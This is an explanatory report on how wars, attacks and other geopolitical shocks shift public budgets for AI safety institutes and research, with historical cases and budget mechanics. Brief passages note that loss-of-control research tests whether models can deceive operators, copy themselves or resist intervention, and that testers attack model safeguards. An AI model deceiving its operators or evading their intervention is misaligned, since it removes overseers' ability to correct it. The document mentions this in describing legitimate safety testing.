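# How geopolitical shocks change public funding for AI safety and research institutions

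## Who pays for AI safety research and how public budgets are set

AI safety research includes studies and tests meant to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Companies, charities and governments all pay for it. Governments started late, with the UK and the United States founding their AI safety institutes only in November 2023. Government funding is also the most exposed to politics. An election can change it, as can an AI incident, meaning harm or a near miss that an AI system causes. A geopolitical shock may also change it. Such a shock is a sudden event between states or armed groups, such as an invasion, an attack or the loss of a security guarantee, that changes how threatened a government believes it is. Afterwards, states often shift public technology programmes from civilian aims toward defence,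 and AI safety research could gain or lose as a result.

### Safety, security and assurance

Two narrower terms, AI security and AI assurance, are closely related to AI safety but matter to different payers. AI security is the part of safety work that deals with hostile use and attack. It covers cyber, chemical and biological misuse, crime, and the protection of AI systems themselves. AI assurance is evidence that a given system works reliably enough for a given use, which is what a buyer usually pays for.

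*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the institute, lists planned work that fits the terms safety, security and assurance. The safety work includes research on loss of control, which tests whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself without help, or adapt when somebody tries to intervene. This is safety rather than security research because it needs no attacker. A security project would measure how much a model helps someone commit cybercrime or make a chemical weapon. For assurance, the paper proposes methods to verify that a system complies with British or foreign rules.

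Attacking a model's safeguards, a project on the same list, belongs under all three terms. Testers, or software working for them, try to get a model to give help that its developer has told it to refuse. They can attack the whole system as a real intruder would, or examine one safeguard closely. The result matters for safety because a model without working safeguards can contribute to serious harm, and for security because the person breaking them may be hostile. A hospital or an army considering buying the system can use the same result as assurance. The research group FAR.AI, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, reports critical vulnerabilities even in AI systems with superhuman abilities.

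### The payers

Public money for this work comes mainly through AI safety institutes, standards bodies, research councils and defence research agencies.

An AI safety institute, whatever its current name, is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The British institute has been called the AI Security Institute (AISI) since February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to its early account of its testing methods. The American institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), in the register of AI policies kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists further institutes in Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore.

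Standards bodies develop measurement methods and technical norms that companies can adopt. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses CAISI, so the country's AI safety institute and its standards body share a budget. Research councils, such as UK Research and Innovation or the US National Science Foundation, give grants mostly to universities, and other scientists judge the proposals. Defence research agencies start from what armed forces need. The best known is the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, and Britain has the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Their parent ministries have far more to spend. AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* quotes an analyst at the data firm PitchBook who put US defence money for autonomous systems and AI at $13.5 billion. That sum is for building and buying such systems, and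 it is unclear how much of it pays for making them safe.

The institutes' budgets are small compared with private funding. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million and AISI's at almost six times that, or a little under $90 million. The largest charitable funder, Coefficient Giving (which is also Transformer's main funder), reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $351 million to AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. A single grant of $160 million, to a new research organisation called Resolution, exceeds the yearly funding of both institutes together. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), which relies on many best guesses, projects another $350 million this year from the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and $250 million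 from the OpenAI Foundation. Company spending is harder to measure, since companies seldom separate safety from other spending. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, judged from rough staffing estimates that safety spending looked like "a rounding error" beside spending on capability. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since increased their safety spending. Anthropic is moving more than 100 further employees to safety projects, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a system that adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers. Even a small share of a company's spending can be large compared with the institutes' budgets. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure for all purposes in the first half of 2026, according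 to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), and one per cent of that would roughly match AISI's annual budget.

### How the two institutes began

The British institute grew out of a taskforce operating since April 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, according to the science secretary's letter to a parliamentary committee (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). It opened on 2 November, during an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The institute took over the taskforce's safety research and testing, while DSIT kept the work of finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*).

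The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The UK government gave it three functions: test advanced systems, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. Early testing was to cover misuse, harm to society (bias, manipulation, effects on democracy), the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The government said the institute would not regulate, declare any system safe, or take responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. Buyers who wanted assurance in the strict sense, a verdict that a particular product was fit for a particular job, would have to get it from another source.

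The 2023 founding paper put "both AI safety and security" in scope and argued that only governments could run tests touching national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. Since the word "security" was there from the start, dating any later turn toward security requires looking at changes in the work and the funding.

The reason for all this was technological. Donelan opened the paper by calling the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The Soviet satellite was a geopolitical shock to the United States in 1957. Donelan used the comparison to convey the urgency of a surprise that came from a company's product, not a hostile state.

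The United States announced its AI safety institute on 1 November 2023, the same week that President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023) placed it in NIST to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, write standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide environments where researchers could test for new risks. The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) also lists algorithmic discrimination and privacy. NIST set up a consortium around the institute and asked companies, universities and others to contribute expertise, models, data, infrastructure or office space (NIST, 2023), so a good part of the institute's resources would come from outside its budget.

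No statute established the American institute. Its authority came from the executive order, which President Trump repealed on the first day of his second term, and from the Commerce Department's general powers. The institute continued under its new name after the repeal, but Transformer reported that Congress still had not written its duties into law by mid-2026.

### From request to spending

Most public budgets go through the same steps, whatever the country. Departments first request money from the finance ministry or budget office. The government or the legislature fixes a total for all spending, which is then divided among departments. The legislature enacts the result as law, and only then can departments spend the money on staff, contracts and grants.

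A small body such as CAISI is several steps removed from decisions about its budget. NIST includes CAISI's needs in its own request, which goes into the Commerce Department's request and then into the president's budget proposal. Congress is free to ignore that proposal. The House and Senate appropriations committees divide the total among subcommittees, and the subcommittee for commerce, justice and science decides what NIST receives. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and some two dozen co-signatories wrote to the leaders of that subcommittee and of the full House committee to ask for more money. According to the letter, Congress had last appropriated $1.85 billion for NIST, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for CAISI. The US financial year starts on 1 October. If Congress has not passed new appropriations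 by then, it usually passes a stopgap law that holds spending near the old level and gives agencies little room to start anything new.

In American budgeting, an *authorisation* is a law that creates or continues a programme and often sets a maximum sum for it. An *appropriation* is the law that lets the agency draw funds from the Treasury. An agency with an authorisation of $100 million and an appropriation of $10 million can spend only $10 million.

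CAISI is in a similar position. A draft bill called the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million for it, Transformer reported. Some members of the House tried to get closer to that figure through another bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, but a procedural rule bars such a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The ceiling was $20 million, which is the amount now in the bill. Even if the bill passes, CAISI will still need a matching appropriation. About a third of its money for 2026 comes from a $10 million loan, spread over two years, rather than directly from either kind of law. The lender is the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that mainly finances upgrades to government computer systems.

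In Britain, the Treasury negotiates with every department in a spending review and fixes its budget for several years at once. The 2025 review set day-to-day budgets up to the financial year 2028–29 and investment budgets for one year more. Parliament still votes on the money annually, but it almost never changes the figures. The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the review sets the department's total and ministers can then decide how much of it the institute gets. If a shock comes in the middle of the period, ministers can reopen the settlement, draw on the Treasury's reserve, or take the money from something else in the same department.

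In either system, budgets change only after a delay, often a year or more after an event. By then an election or an AI incident may also have occurred, which makes it hard to tell which event changed the funding.

### Defence research, civilian research and dual use

Research and development (R&D) is systematic work to gain new knowledge or to turn knowledge into new products and methods. Defence R&D is the part with a military purpose, and civilian R&D is everything else, including medicine, energy and basic physics. Statisticians generally classify R&D by its main purpose rather than by who funds it, so a defence ministry that pays for research on ordinary weather forecasting may be funding civilian R&D.

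Much technology will not stay on one side of this line. Dual use is the term for knowledge or technology that serves both civilian and military purposes. The radar satellites of the Finnish company ICEYE can map a flood or a tank column. Chatham House, a London think tank, counts ICEYE among the newer firms that have entered defence markets in recent years, in part because governments have pushed for dual-use technologies. AI testing has the same quality, since a method for breaking the safeguards of a customer-service chatbot may work on a military planning tool. (The founding paper of the British institute uses "dual-use capabilities" more loosely, for anything in a model that could help a malicious person. That usage concerns misuse and does not require a military user.)

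### Three senses of "funding follows"

AI safety funding follows a shock if the shock increases the amount, increases its share of the budget, or changes the work being funded. Each of these can happen without the others. Suppose a country's technology ministry pays for an AI safety institute, and then a neighbouring country goes to war. The institute's funding could rise while its share of the budget falls, or stay the same while its work changes.

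| | Before the war | After the war |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry's whole budget | 1,000 million | 1,500 million |
| Institute's budget | 40 million | 48 million |
| Institute's share | 4% | 3.2% |
| Institute's spending on loss of control | 30 million | 20 million |
| Institute's spending on misuse and attacks | 10 million | 28 million |

The institute's budget has grown by a fifth, so a minister could truthfully announce record funding for AI safety. Its share of the ministry's spending has fallen because most of the ministry's new money went to other things, say drones and secure communications. The mix of research it funds has changed more than either the budget or the share. Work on loss of control received three quarters of the institute's budget before the war and about 42 per cent after it, a cut of a third in money terms even though the total budget grew.

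A claim that a funding share rose means little unless the larger budget is specified. For example, the $10 million that Congress appropriated for CAISI is about 18 per cent of NIST's AI funding and about half of one per cent of NIST's total appropriation.

A funding change that follows a shock may have another cause. If the ministry had promised the institute its 48 million in a spending review two years before the war, the war did not cause the rise. It may still have caused the institute to shift its research from loss of control to misuse, which its managers could have done within the existing budget.

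## What counts as a geopolitical shock, and how much its scale matters

A geopolitical shock must be sudden, come from outside the country whose budget is being studied, and make that country's leaders feel more threatened. The first two conditions matter because a budget change is easier to trace to an event that has a clear date and that someone else caused. Leaders who saw an event coming might have set aside money for it in an earlier budget. If they chose the event themselves, as a government does when it starts a war, the same decision would produce both the war and the spending, so neither would explain the other.

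An event can act as a geopolitical shock to public budgets if legislators believe it poses a foreign threat, even if they are wrong. Within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to American newsrooms and two senators, and five people died. Many in Washington suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq, and Congress voted large sums for defence against biological weapons in the 2002 and 2003 budgets. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was an American scientist at an army laboratory, which would make the letters a domestic crime.

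### Rivalries, AI incidents and elections

The competition between the United States and China over chips and AI is too gradual to count as a shock. It may well shift more funding in a decade than any single attack, but researchers can't compare budgets before and after it because it has no clear start date. A specific event within the rivalry, such as a blockade of Taiwan, would have a clear start date.

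An AI incident can be as sudden as an invasion and can alarm the same ministers, but the AI incidents of 2026 are a separate cause because the harm comes from an AI system and need not involve a hostile state. The distinction is less clear if a foreign intelligence service uses a model to shut down a power grid. Ministers might respond by hardening the country's networks against that service or by paying for more tests of the model, and their choice is a fair indication of which part of the event concerned them.

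A change of government is a domestic event, not a geopolitical shock. President Trump's repeal of the executive order on AI, for example, was not a response to a foreign attack. But a shock and an election can happen close together. Three days before Spain's March 2004 general election, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 190 people. The opposition won and withdrew Spain's troops from Iraq. Any change in Spanish security spending that year could have come from the bombings, the new government, or both.

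### Attributing a budget change to a shock

The timing of a funding change, the government's stated reasons for it and a comparison with states less exposed to the shock all help to show whether the shock caused the change, but each can mislead on its own.

To count as an effect of the shock, a change in funding has to come after it, in a budget that somebody could still alter. The earlier trend also matters. An institute whose funding grew by 10 per cent a year for five years before an invasion, and by 10 per cent again after it, has not gained from the invasion.

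Bills, budget requests and ministers' speeches give reasons for funding decisions. These reasons are the strongest evidence when stating them is against the speaker's interest, for example when a minister names the programme that will lose money. Reasons that only help the speaker are weaker evidence, because after an attack almost every agency has an incentive to describe its existing plans as a response in order to get new money.

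The comparison is the most demanding part of the test. Suppose that E is the budget in a country exposed to the shock and U the budget in a similar country that was not. The estimated effect is then

(E after − E before) − (U after − U before).

If the exposed country's AI safety budget rises from 40 to 60 million and the other country's from 40 to 52 million, the estimated effect of the shock is 8 million rather than 20. The other 12 million probably reflects something both countries experienced, such as a striking new AI model. The calculation assumes that the two budgets would have moved in parallel without the shock, which nobody can observe. It also requires an unexposed country, and a large shock may affect every country. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, governments far from the front raised defence spending too. Comparing Poland with Portugal therefore measures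 the effect of being nearer to the danger, and will tend to understate the war's total effect.

Researchers can often carry out only part of the test. For example, Gao and Ding (2026), in *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure*, fitted separate trends to Estonian research projects before and after 2014, the year war began in eastern Ukraine. This comparison provides evidence about timing.

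### Measuring scale from newspapers

Testing whether bigger shocks shift more public funding requires a measure of their size. The most widely used one comes from *Measuring Geopolitical Risk* (Caldara and Iacoviello, 2022). Caldara and Iacoviello, economists at the US Federal Reserve, count newspaper articles about wars, terrorism and tension between states, including threats that have not yet materialized. Their main index starts in 1985 and uses six American newspapers, three British and one Canadian. A longer version goes back to 1900 and uses three American papers.

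A computer does the counting. It looks for pairs of terms that suggest danger, such as "war" or "conflict" within two words of "threat" or "risk". For military build-ups the two terms can be anywhere in the article, so "weapons" in the first paragraph and "blockade" in the last would do. The search covers eight categories, five of them for threats and three for acts, such as the outbreak of a war or a terrorist attack. It throws out any article with a word that tends to signal a false alarm, including "movie", "anniversary" and "game". The index for a month is then

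100 × (share of that month's articles that match) ÷ (average share over a base period).

A reading of 200 means that the newspapers devoted twice the usual share of their articles to geopolitical danger.

The level of the index is a poor guide to how sudden an event is, because coverage of a long war stays high throughout. Caldara and Iacoviello therefore predict each month's reading from the previous three months and treat the unpredicted part as the shock. The table lists some of the largest shocks since 1900, from the long version of the index.

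| Month | Event | Index | Unpredicted part |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1914 | First World War begins | 472 | 342 |
| September 1939 | Second World War begins | 484 | 319 |
| December 1941 | Pearl Harbor | 448 | 246 |
| September 2001 | Attacks on New York and Washington | 290 | 238 |
| July 1950 | Korean War | 242 | 144 |
| October 1962 | Cuban Missile Crisis | 228 | 121 |
| June 1944 | D-Day landings | 473 | 108 |

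Newspapers gave about as much space to danger in the month of D-Day as in August 1914, but by 1944 readers had been living with the war for years, and the unpredicted part of that coverage was less than a third as large. By that measure, the attacks of 2001 come close to Pearl Harbor. In *Iran war among the biggest geopolitical shocks in 50 years*, Ruiz, an analyst at the broker CMC Markets, reports a weekly reading of 350 during the conflict involving Iran and says that only four other episodes in half a century had gone higher: the two wars with Iraq, the attacks of 2001 and the invasion of Ukraine. Weekly readings vary more than monthly ones, so that number is not comparable with those in the table.

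Caldara and Iacoviello checked their automated index against human readings of the news. They and their assistants scored the headlines on 44,000 front pages of the *New York Times*, and the results had a correlation of 0.86 with the automated index, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A second index, built from more than 7,000 articles coded by hand, had a correlation of 0.93 with the automated index on annual figures.

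The search still misses about half of the relevant articles. It flagged 3.3 per cent of all articles. *The AI-GPR Index* (Iacoviello and Tong, 2026), a preliminary draft, reports that about 21 per cent of those were not really about geopolitical risk, while 2.6 per cent of the articles it did not flag were. Out of 1,000 articles, the search therefore flags 33, of which 26 are relevant, and misses another 25. This does little harm when spotting spikes, so long as the number of relevant articles missed rises and falls with the number caught.

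Iacoviello and Tong address the limits of word lists by having a language model read the headline and first 2,000 characters of each article and score it from 0 to 1. The model can recognise a phrase such as "armed confrontation" that contains none of the listed words, and it can tell a report on a war from a review of a war film. But nobody can inspect its reasoning the way they can inspect a word list.

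The index would have other gaps even if a machine read the articles perfectly. Caldara and Iacoviello acknowledge that it may not properly measure changes that unfold over several years, such as the fall of communism in eastern Europe. They also publish indexes for individual countries, now 44 of them, by counting the matching articles that name the country or its main city. Since the articles come from three American newspapers, the index for Japan reflects how much danger American journalists associate with Japan, which might differ from a Japanese finance minister's view.

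A shock can be small by this measure and still change research policy. Sputnik is not among the fifteen largest shocks. The search would have missed many articles about it because a satellite launch involved no troops, ultimatum or fighting. The fall of France in June 1940, which set off America's scientific mobilisation, is also missing, probably because newspapers were already full of war news.

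The index is also only loosely related to expected military spending. Caldara and Iacoviello compared it with a series by the economist Valerie Ramey, who used *Business Week* and other newspapers to estimate how news changed expected US military spending. From 1900 to 2016 the correlation between the two was 0.29. The index was above its historical average in 15 of the 16 quarters when the news implied extra military spending worth more than 5 per cent of national income, but it has often been high without such news.

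### Displacement and the ratchet

Governments may withdraw emergency funding once the emergency ends. Two theories, one from Britain and one from the United States, give reasons to expect some of it to continue.

Peacock and Wiseman (1961), in *The Growth in Government Expenditure and National Income*, studied British public spending since 1890. It did not climb smoothly. It ran along a plateau, shot up in wartime, and came down to a higher plateau than before. They called this the displacement effect, and their explanation goes in steps:

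1. In peacetime, voters tolerate roughly the taxes they are used to.
2. Governments would like to spend more than those taxes bring in, so they have programmes waiting.
3. A war makes people accept taxes that they would have refused before.
4. When the war ends they have become used to the higher taxes, and the government spends the money on the programmes it had been waiting to start.

Britain, for example, began deducting income tax from most employees' wages in 1944 and still does. Peacock and Wiseman also argued that war can expose problems people had ignored, such as the poor health of city children, and so create demand for new kinds of spending. They called this the inspection effect.

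The American economic historian Robert Higgs put more weight on government powers than on spending. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that a crisis makes the public demand action, and officials have strong reasons to provide it. Because open taxation would show people what the action costs, governments prefer to conscript, ration and fix prices, and the public underestimates the cost. After the crisis, governments give up some of the new powers but keep others, since officials, contractors and beneficiaries all defend what they have gained. People have also grown used to a more active state, so they resist less in the next crisis. Higgs's ratchet effect depends on this change of opinion and can occur even if spending returns to its earlier level, so budget data alone cannot refute his theory.

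The statistical evidence for displacement is mixed. Henry and Olekalns (2010), in *Peacock and Wiseman's displacement hypothesis*, found four abrupt changes in British public spending as a share of national income since 1836, only two of which coincided with major upheavals. Legrenzi (2004), in *The Displacement Effect in the Growth of Governments*, found some evidence that resistance to tax-financed spending in Italy was lower after the war, as the third and fourth steps require. Legrenzi also found that rising national income had a permanent influence on the size of government, which would have increased spending in any case.

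Government spending can also rise as a share of national income after a crisis for reasons unrelated to tolerance of taxes. Suppose a government spends 40 out of a national income of 100. If income falls to 90 and spending stays the same, the share rises from 40 to 44.4 per cent without any decision to spend more. The economist Richard Bird argued in the early 1970s that recessions raise the share in this way because governments cut their plans more slowly than the economy shrinks and do not bring the share back down in good years. James Buchanan and Richard Wagner blamed politicians for running deficits in bad years and failing to run surpluses in good ones.

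Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure*, tested for such a ratchet in Sweden and the United Kingdom with data from the early nineteenth century onward. In simplified form, their model is

change in spending share = constant + *b* × (income above trend) + *c* × (income below trend).

A ratchet requires *b* and *c* to differ, so that a slump raises the share by more than an equally large boom lowers it. Durevall and Henrekson found some sign of this between the world wars, but it seemed short-lived. In Britain after 1948 the response was again uneven, but because spending grew fast in good years, the reverse of what Bird had proposed. They concluded that the ratchet is not a general cause of the growth of government. The age structure of the population explained part of the remaining growth, since children need schools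 and old people need pensions.

How much does this count against displacement by war? Less than the verdict suggests. The model detects a ratchet that works through booms and recessions. A world war is a different sort of event, and there have been only two of them, which is too few for statistics to settle much. All these studies also concern total public spending. A state can return to its old size after a war and keep a new laboratory, or grow permanently and close one. For a single research budget it is simpler to ask what fraction of the increase survived:

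(budget ten years on − budget before) ÷ (budget at its height − budget before).

A budget that goes from 40 to 100 and then back to 60 has kept a third of its increase.

### The wartime research office

In June 1940, days after France fell, President Roosevelt set up a committee of scientists to work on weapons. A year later he gave it money and wider powers as the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Both steps came before the attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war, so the attack could not have prompted the office's creation, although it greatly enlarged the work.

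The engineer Vannevar Bush ran OSRD and answered to the president instead of the armed services. Civilians managed the research, although the military used most of it. OSRD worked mostly through contracts with universities and companies, worth roughly half a billion dollars, which let scientists stay in or near their own laboratories. The results included better radar, the proximity fuse (which sets off a shell near its target) and methods for mass-producing penicillin. OSRD also started the atomic bomb project, which the Army later took over.

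Total federal spending on research and development rose from about $74 million in 1940 to $1.59 billion in 1945. It fell to $855 million by 1948, then recovered to $1.08 billion in fiscal year 1950. The Korean War began five days before that fiscal year ended, so 1950 is the last year of spending unaffected by a new shock. Two thirds of the wartime increase remained by then in cash terms, and about half after adjusting for inflation.

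The government closed OSRD in 1947, and several agencies took over its work. The Navy began to fund university science, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) took over medical contracts, and a new civilian commission took charge of atomic energy, including nuclear weapons. Bush had wanted a single civilian foundation for basic research. He got the National Science Foundation in 1950, after five years of argument over who should control it.

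The effects of OSRD's contracts outlasted the office. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on all the inventions OSRD had funded to track what happened afterwards in the places and technologies that received the money. Patenting there grew into clusters, where inventors in one field were unusually concentrated, and high-technology start-ups and jobs increased too. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s. Gross and Sampat attribute them to agglomeration, in which inventors and firms in the same field gain from being near one another, so an early lead tends to grow.

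That is good evidence of where invention grew, but a comparison between places makes it harder to tell whether the whole country invented more, since a thriving cluster may draw its engineers from somewhere else. Bush's office also picked strong laboratories, some of which would have done well anyway. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, the same two economists, Gross and Sampat, caution against generalising too freely from that war. It is uncommon for a research office to have a nation's factories and scientists behind it and an army waiting for the results.

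### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. The satellite harmed nobody, but a rocket that could put it into orbit could probably carry a nuclear warhead to Chicago. The launch also suggested that Soviet science and schooling had overtaken America's.

The Defense Department acted first, creating the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) in February 1958 with an initial appropriation of $520 million. For a few months ARPA was in effect the American space programme. President Eisenhower wanted space exploration under civilian control, and in July he signed the law that created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), which soon took over ARPA's civilian space projects. ARPA lost its military space work to the armed services not long afterwards, and its budget was about $250 million a year for much of the 1960s.

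The National Defense Education Act followed in September 1958. It put roughly a billion dollars, over several years, into student loans, fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. Its opening section appealed to "the security of the Nation". Supporters of federal aid to education had failed for years to pass such a bill. The law therefore fits Peacock and Wiseman's second and third steps rather well, since the proposal already existed and the shock removed the resistance to it.

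The National Science Foundation had the largest proportional increase. Before the launch, Congress had voted it $40 million for 1958. Its appropriation rose to $134 million the next year, never fell below that level, and was nearly $500 million by 1968.

The changes of 1958 do well on the attribution test, because they came within a year of Sputnik and the people who made them said why. NASA's later growth is harder to attribute to Sputnik. The agency that NASA replaced had a budget of about $117 million in 1958, and NASA spent $5.9 billion in 1966. Most of that rise followed President Kennedy's decision in May 1961 to send astronauts to the moon. By then a new administration had taken office, an invasion of Cuba had failed, and a Russian had become the first man in space. Sputnik explains why Kennedy had a civilian agency to give the job to, but it does not explain all of the increase in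 spending.

### September 2001 and the anthrax letters

The attacks of 2001 increased funding for the armed forces far more than for any other recipient. American defence spending rose from about $305 billion in 2001 to about $705 billion in 2011, largely because of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

Biodefence, the protection of people against deliberately spread disease, was funded differently. Although the Army had a biodefence laboratory and long experience, Congress gave most of the new research money to NIH, a civilian agency whose scientists study infectious disease in general. NIH's spending on biodefence rose from about $50 million in 2001 to about $1.5 billion in 2003. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), also civilian, increased its funding for states to prepare for such an attack from less than $100 million a year to more than $900 million in 2002. In 2004 Congress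 set aside a further $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs that had no commercial market.

NIH also shows why the size of the surrounding budget matters. Its total funding doubled between 1998 and 2003, but Congress had begun that doubling before the attacks, so terrorism can't explain the whole rise. The shock did change how part of the money was used. In 2005 more than 750 microbiologists complained in an open letter to the head of NIH that grants for work on anthrax, plague and a few similar diseases had multiplied, while grants for bacteria that caused far more illness had fallen. NIH disputed that the increase had caused the decrease.

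A decade later, NIH was still spending roughly $1.5 billion a year on biodefence. That preserved nearly all of the increase in nominal terms, though inflation had reduced the money's value by about a fifth. The comparison is approximate because NIH had begun counting research on naturally emerging infections as biodefence. The CDC's grants to the states fell more, and by 2012 were about a third below their early level.

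### What scale explains

Total defence spending followed the size of the shock in these three cases. It rose from under 2 per cent of national income in 1940 to more than a third by the end of the Second World War. After September 2001 it rose from about 3 per cent to nearly 5. After Sputnik it hardly moved, from about $45 billion in 1957 to $49 billion in 1959. Three cases from one country cannot establish a rule, and all three are famous because governments reacted to them. Still, the pattern is consistent with the lopsided relation between the newspaper index and news of military spending.

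Scale is much less help in predicting who receives research money.

| Budget | Who ran it | Before | At its height | Ten years on | Increase kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal research, Second World War | Military and civilian | $74 million (1940) | $1.59 billion (1945) | $1.08 billion (1950) | Two thirds |
| ARPA | Military | None | $520 million (1958) | About $250 million (late 1960s) | About half |
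| NASA | Civilian | $117 million (1958) | $5.9 billion (1966) | $4.7 billion (1968) | Four fifths |
| National Science Foundation | Civilian | $40 million (1958) | Still rising | Nearly $500 million (1968) | All, and more |
| NIH biodefence | Civilian | About $50 million (2001) | About $1.5 billion (2003) | About $1.5 billion (2011) | Nearly all |
| CDC grants to states | Civilian | Under $100 million (2001) | Over $900 million (2002) | About $600 million (2012) | About three fifths |

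The sums are rounded and not adjusted for inflation, which makes the later ones look larger by comparison. NASA's four fifths also partly reflects the choice of year, since 1968 came soon after its spending peaked. By 1971, ten years after Kennedy's decision, its spending had fallen to $3.4 billion.

The largest of the shocks produced a civilian-run office that worked for the military. The attacks of 2001 brought more money to both the armed forces and civilian health agencies. Sputnik, the smallest shock by the newspaper measure, was a military scare that mainly benefited civilian agencies. Defence took about four fifths of federal research money in 1960 but only about half by the middle of the decade, because NASA had grown so fast. Eisenhower's preference for a civilian space agency and Congress's choice of NIH affected where the money went more than the size of either shock did. In each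 case, they were choosing among agencies that could plausibly do the work. A bigger shock therefore makes a bigger total likely, but an AI safety institute's share depends on whether the people dividing the money see testing AI models as part of the response.

Funding did not last longer after larger shocks either. The wartime increase was by far the largest relative to previous government spending on research, but it shrank by a third within five years of the war's end. NIH's biodefence money and the National Science Foundation's grants followed smaller shocks and held up better. Both went to permanent agencies, where university scientists applied again every few years, whereas OSRD was a temporary office that Bush had always meant to close.

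## Budget rules that move money toward defence

Existing budget rules, and the changes politicians make to them after a shock, tend to favour defence because most exceptions apply to a short list of purposes that excludes civilian research. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, governments have exempted defence from borrowing limits, moved money to it from other budgets, lent money for it, opened civilian research funds to projects with military uses, and added money outside the normal annual budget total.

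### Exemption from a borrowing limit

Germany's constitution contains a rule called the debt brake, which limits the federal deficit to 0.35 per cent of national income, or about €15 billion a year, after adjusting for the state of the economy. Three days after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a €100 billion fund for the armed forces. The loans far exceeded the limit, so the fund required a constitutional amendment. The conservative opposition, whose votes Scholz needed, insisted that the armed forces get all of the money, so cybersecurity stayed in the ordinary budget.

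In March 2025 Germany amended the constitution again, this time creating a permanent exemption without a ceiling. In translation, Article 109 now exempts "defence expenditure", federal spending on "civil defence and the protection of the population", "the intelligence services", "the protection of information technology systems" and "assistance to states attacked in violation of international law". The exemption starts once spending on these purposes passes a threshold:

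exempt borrowing = spending on the listed purposes − 1 per cent of national income.

One per cent of German national income is about €43 billion. If the government spends €90 billion on the listed purposes, it has to fit €43 billion into the ordinary budget and can borrow the other €47 billion freely. Germany is already past the threshold, so every additional euro for a listed purpose is exempt from the borrowing limit.

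The protection of IT systems was added to the list to win the Greens' votes. The first draft, from the conservatives and the Social Democrats, exempted only defence, but they needed the Greens for a two-thirds majority, and the Greens wanted a broader definition of security. As a result, a German office that looks for weaknesses hackers could exploit in AI models has a fair claim to exempt money. Research on whether a model might deceive its own operators involves no attacker, so it would be harder to fit under any of the five headings and would have to compete with universities, roads and pensions for ordinary money.

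The amendment passed both chambers within 17 days of its announcement. Friedrich Merz, the election winner and incoming chancellor, hurried it through the outgoing parliament because parties outside the deal would hold more than a third of the seats in the new one, enough to block it. He had campaigned on keeping the debt brake, then gave the threat to peace in Europe as his reason for loosening it. He lost credibility with his own voters by doing so, which makes his stated reason better evidence than most ministerial statements. The election is also a weak alternative explanation for the change, since he had promised roughly the opposite.

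Civilian research may gain from such an exemption at first. Germany's ordinary defence budget for 2024 was about €52 billion, so the exemption moved at least €9 billion a year outside the limit. Parliament could spend the freed money on laboratories, but it is not required to. The cost comes later, because interest is still paid from the ordinary budget. In July 2025 the finance ministry projected that interest payments would roughly double by 2029, to more than €60 billion a year. Some of that interest is on borrowing for a separate €500 billion infrastructure fund from the same package.

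The European Union (EU) has loosened its deficit rules to let member states exceed the limits by up to 1.5 per cent of national income for four years if the extra money goes to defence. EU governments approved this for 15 countries in July 2025. The definition of defence comes from an international classification of public spending, and it covers defence research but not civilian research on the same technology.

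### Transfer from another budget

A transfer funds defence with money that a finance minister has already promised to something else. On 25 February 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, told Parliament that defence spending would rise from 2.3 to 2.5 per cent of national income by April 2027, and that he would pay for the increase by cutting foreign aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent. Each change was worth roughly £6 billion a year.

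Starmer could cut aid without a new law because the 2015 act that sets the aid target of 0.7 per cent lets ministers miss it if they explain why to Parliament. The decision was therefore quick, but the money took two years to move because aid projects run on contracts.

The link between the shock and the transfer is unusually clear. Starmer named the programme that would lose money and said he was unhappy about the cut, and his development minister resigned three days later. It is less clear which event prompted the decision. He cited the danger from Russia, but he spoke two days before meeting President Trump, who wanted European allies to pay more for their own defence.

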